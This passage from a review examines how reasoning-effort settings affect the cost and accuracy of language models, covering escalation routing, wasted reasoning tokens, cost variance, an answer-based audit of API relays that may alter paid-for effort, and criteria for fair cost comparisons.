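Zellinger and Thomson had a small model estimate whether its own answer was true, and passed doubtful questions to a large reasoning model. If waiting was free, sending every question to the large model was generally better than this escalation once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, whose estimates were unusually accurate. When it was the small model, escalation remained better at most prices of delay, even when a mistake cost $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson warn that Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its estimates look more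 accurate than they were.

### Extra reasoning that changes nothing

Zeng and colleagues recorded where Kimi K3's tokens went as its effort setting increased. From "low" to "high", the model wrote 0.99 million more tokens and its success rate rose from 69.7% to 78.4%. From "high" to "max", it wrote another 0.80 million tokens without a measurable improvement. Of those 0.80 million, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change and 12% to tasks that only "max" solved. On tasks that both levels solved, "max" cost 1.62 times as much as "high".

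Not all of the extra text can be removed, however. Zeng and colleagues had another model mark text that repeated known information, padded a reply or explored something that turned out to be unnecessary. Across six models, it marked about 18% of output tokens. At "max", however, it classified 66% of Kimi K3's reasoning as useful. A model can use many tokens sensibly checking a solution that was already right.

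They also deleted repetition and padding from the reasoning while the model was working. Removing 41% of the reasoning barely changed the success rate on software tasks, which went from 89.0% to 89.5%. On a second benchmark, removing 46% lowered the success rate from 65.0% to 62.3%. The model had already written the deleted text and a judge had to read it, so this procedure would not save much by itself. The results do support the earlier argument that developers could shorten models' reasoning.

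A router tested in one agent program may also save much less in another. Kimi K3 wrote over four times as much reasoning in one program as in another, on the same tasks and at the same effort setting.

### Differences in cost without a difference in effort

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, compared two ways of asking Claude Sonnet 5 to solve the 30 AIME 2026 problems. One request specified high effort and the other left the effort setting out. Moon ran each request five times per problem and included the cost of attempts that gave a wrong answer or no answer.

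| Request | Correct | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort specified | 92.7% | $0.0803 | $0.0867 |
| Setting left out | 91.3% | $0.0700 | $0.0766 |

Explicitly requesting high effort from Sonnet 5 cost about 1 cent more per attempt than using the default setting (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents), even though the documented default is already high effort and both requests should have produced the same behaviour. The difference in accuracy could be anywhere from −2.7 to +4.7 points. Moon always sent the explicit request first, and says that the order or short-term changes in the service could have affected the result. Two nominally identical settings can thus differ in cost by about 15%, which is as large as some of the savings reported for routing.

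Costs also varied widely between identical requests. On one problem, requests with effort explicitly set to high returned some wrong answers for less than a tenth of a cent each and a right one for 39 cents. An average over a few attempts can therefore depend heavily on one expensive run.

The cost per correct answer is also incomplete, because it leaves out the harm caused by wrong answers. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Thirty problems are too few to establish that the difference in accuracy is real, but if it is, Fable is worth its price when a wrong answer costs more than about $2.90.

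### Whether buyers get the effort they pay for

Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a *credence good*, a service whose value buyers can't judge even after receiving it, such as some car repairs. Customers can't tell from a right answer whether less effort would have been enough. When the reasoning is hidden, they also can't see how much work the model did.

The problem is worse when buyers get access through a *relay*, a company that passes requests on to the model's provider. A relay can lower the reasoning effort to save money or raise it to charge for more tokens, and it can falsify the reported token counts. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that uses only the answers. The buyer sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort paid for and once at a lower level. If the relay treats both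 requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one.

The test measures the evidence as winnings from betting on that coin. A bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction f of the current total on the paid answer in each round. The total is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, and stays the same after a tie. The test averages this total over all values of f between 0 and 1, and certifies the relay when the average reaches 20. With a fair coin, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Six straight wins give an average of 18.1 and seven give 31.9, so the test can detect a clear difference in quality in 14 requests.

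The researchers could apply the test to 20 of 27 models. On a relay they controlled, it certified every honest service but also 3.7% of those with lowered effort. They then ran 89 audits of seven commercial relays. Six relays failed at least one audit. Nine results looked like lowered effort and eleven like raised effort. One relay that appeared to raise effort charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another relay that handled such requests normally.

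A relay can fail an audit without cheating. The 5% limit caps the chance of certifying a dishonest relay, but the chance of failing an honest one has no such cap. The models also changed over time. The accuracy gap between two effort levels of Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 7 to 26 points across four dates. The audits covered only relays, so they provide no evidence about companies that sell their own models.

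The test was impractical for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 because low effort solved nearly all the puzzles that high effort did. On tasks like these, a router for the strongest models can gain little accuracy by choosing higher effort, but it could still save money by choosing low effort.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every policy the same number of attempts and the same check. If a retry policy can run the tests after its first attempt, the fixed setting should be allowed to as well. The comparison should also include the best fixed setting, which may not be the highest, and a random mix of settings with the same total cost as the router.

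A cost estimate has to include every call, including the router's own calls, failed attempts and checks. It should use the prices the operator would actually pay for cached and uncached text. Routers for conversations or long tasks need to be tested on whole sessions, because one routing decision changes the cost of the next.

Experimenters should report waiting time separately from the bill, so that readers can decide what it is worth to them, including nothing when nobody is waiting. They should also show how the ranking changes with the loss from a wrong answer. Because results can vary so much between identical requests, they should repeat each task several times at every setting, in random order, and report the uncertainty in cost and accuracy.
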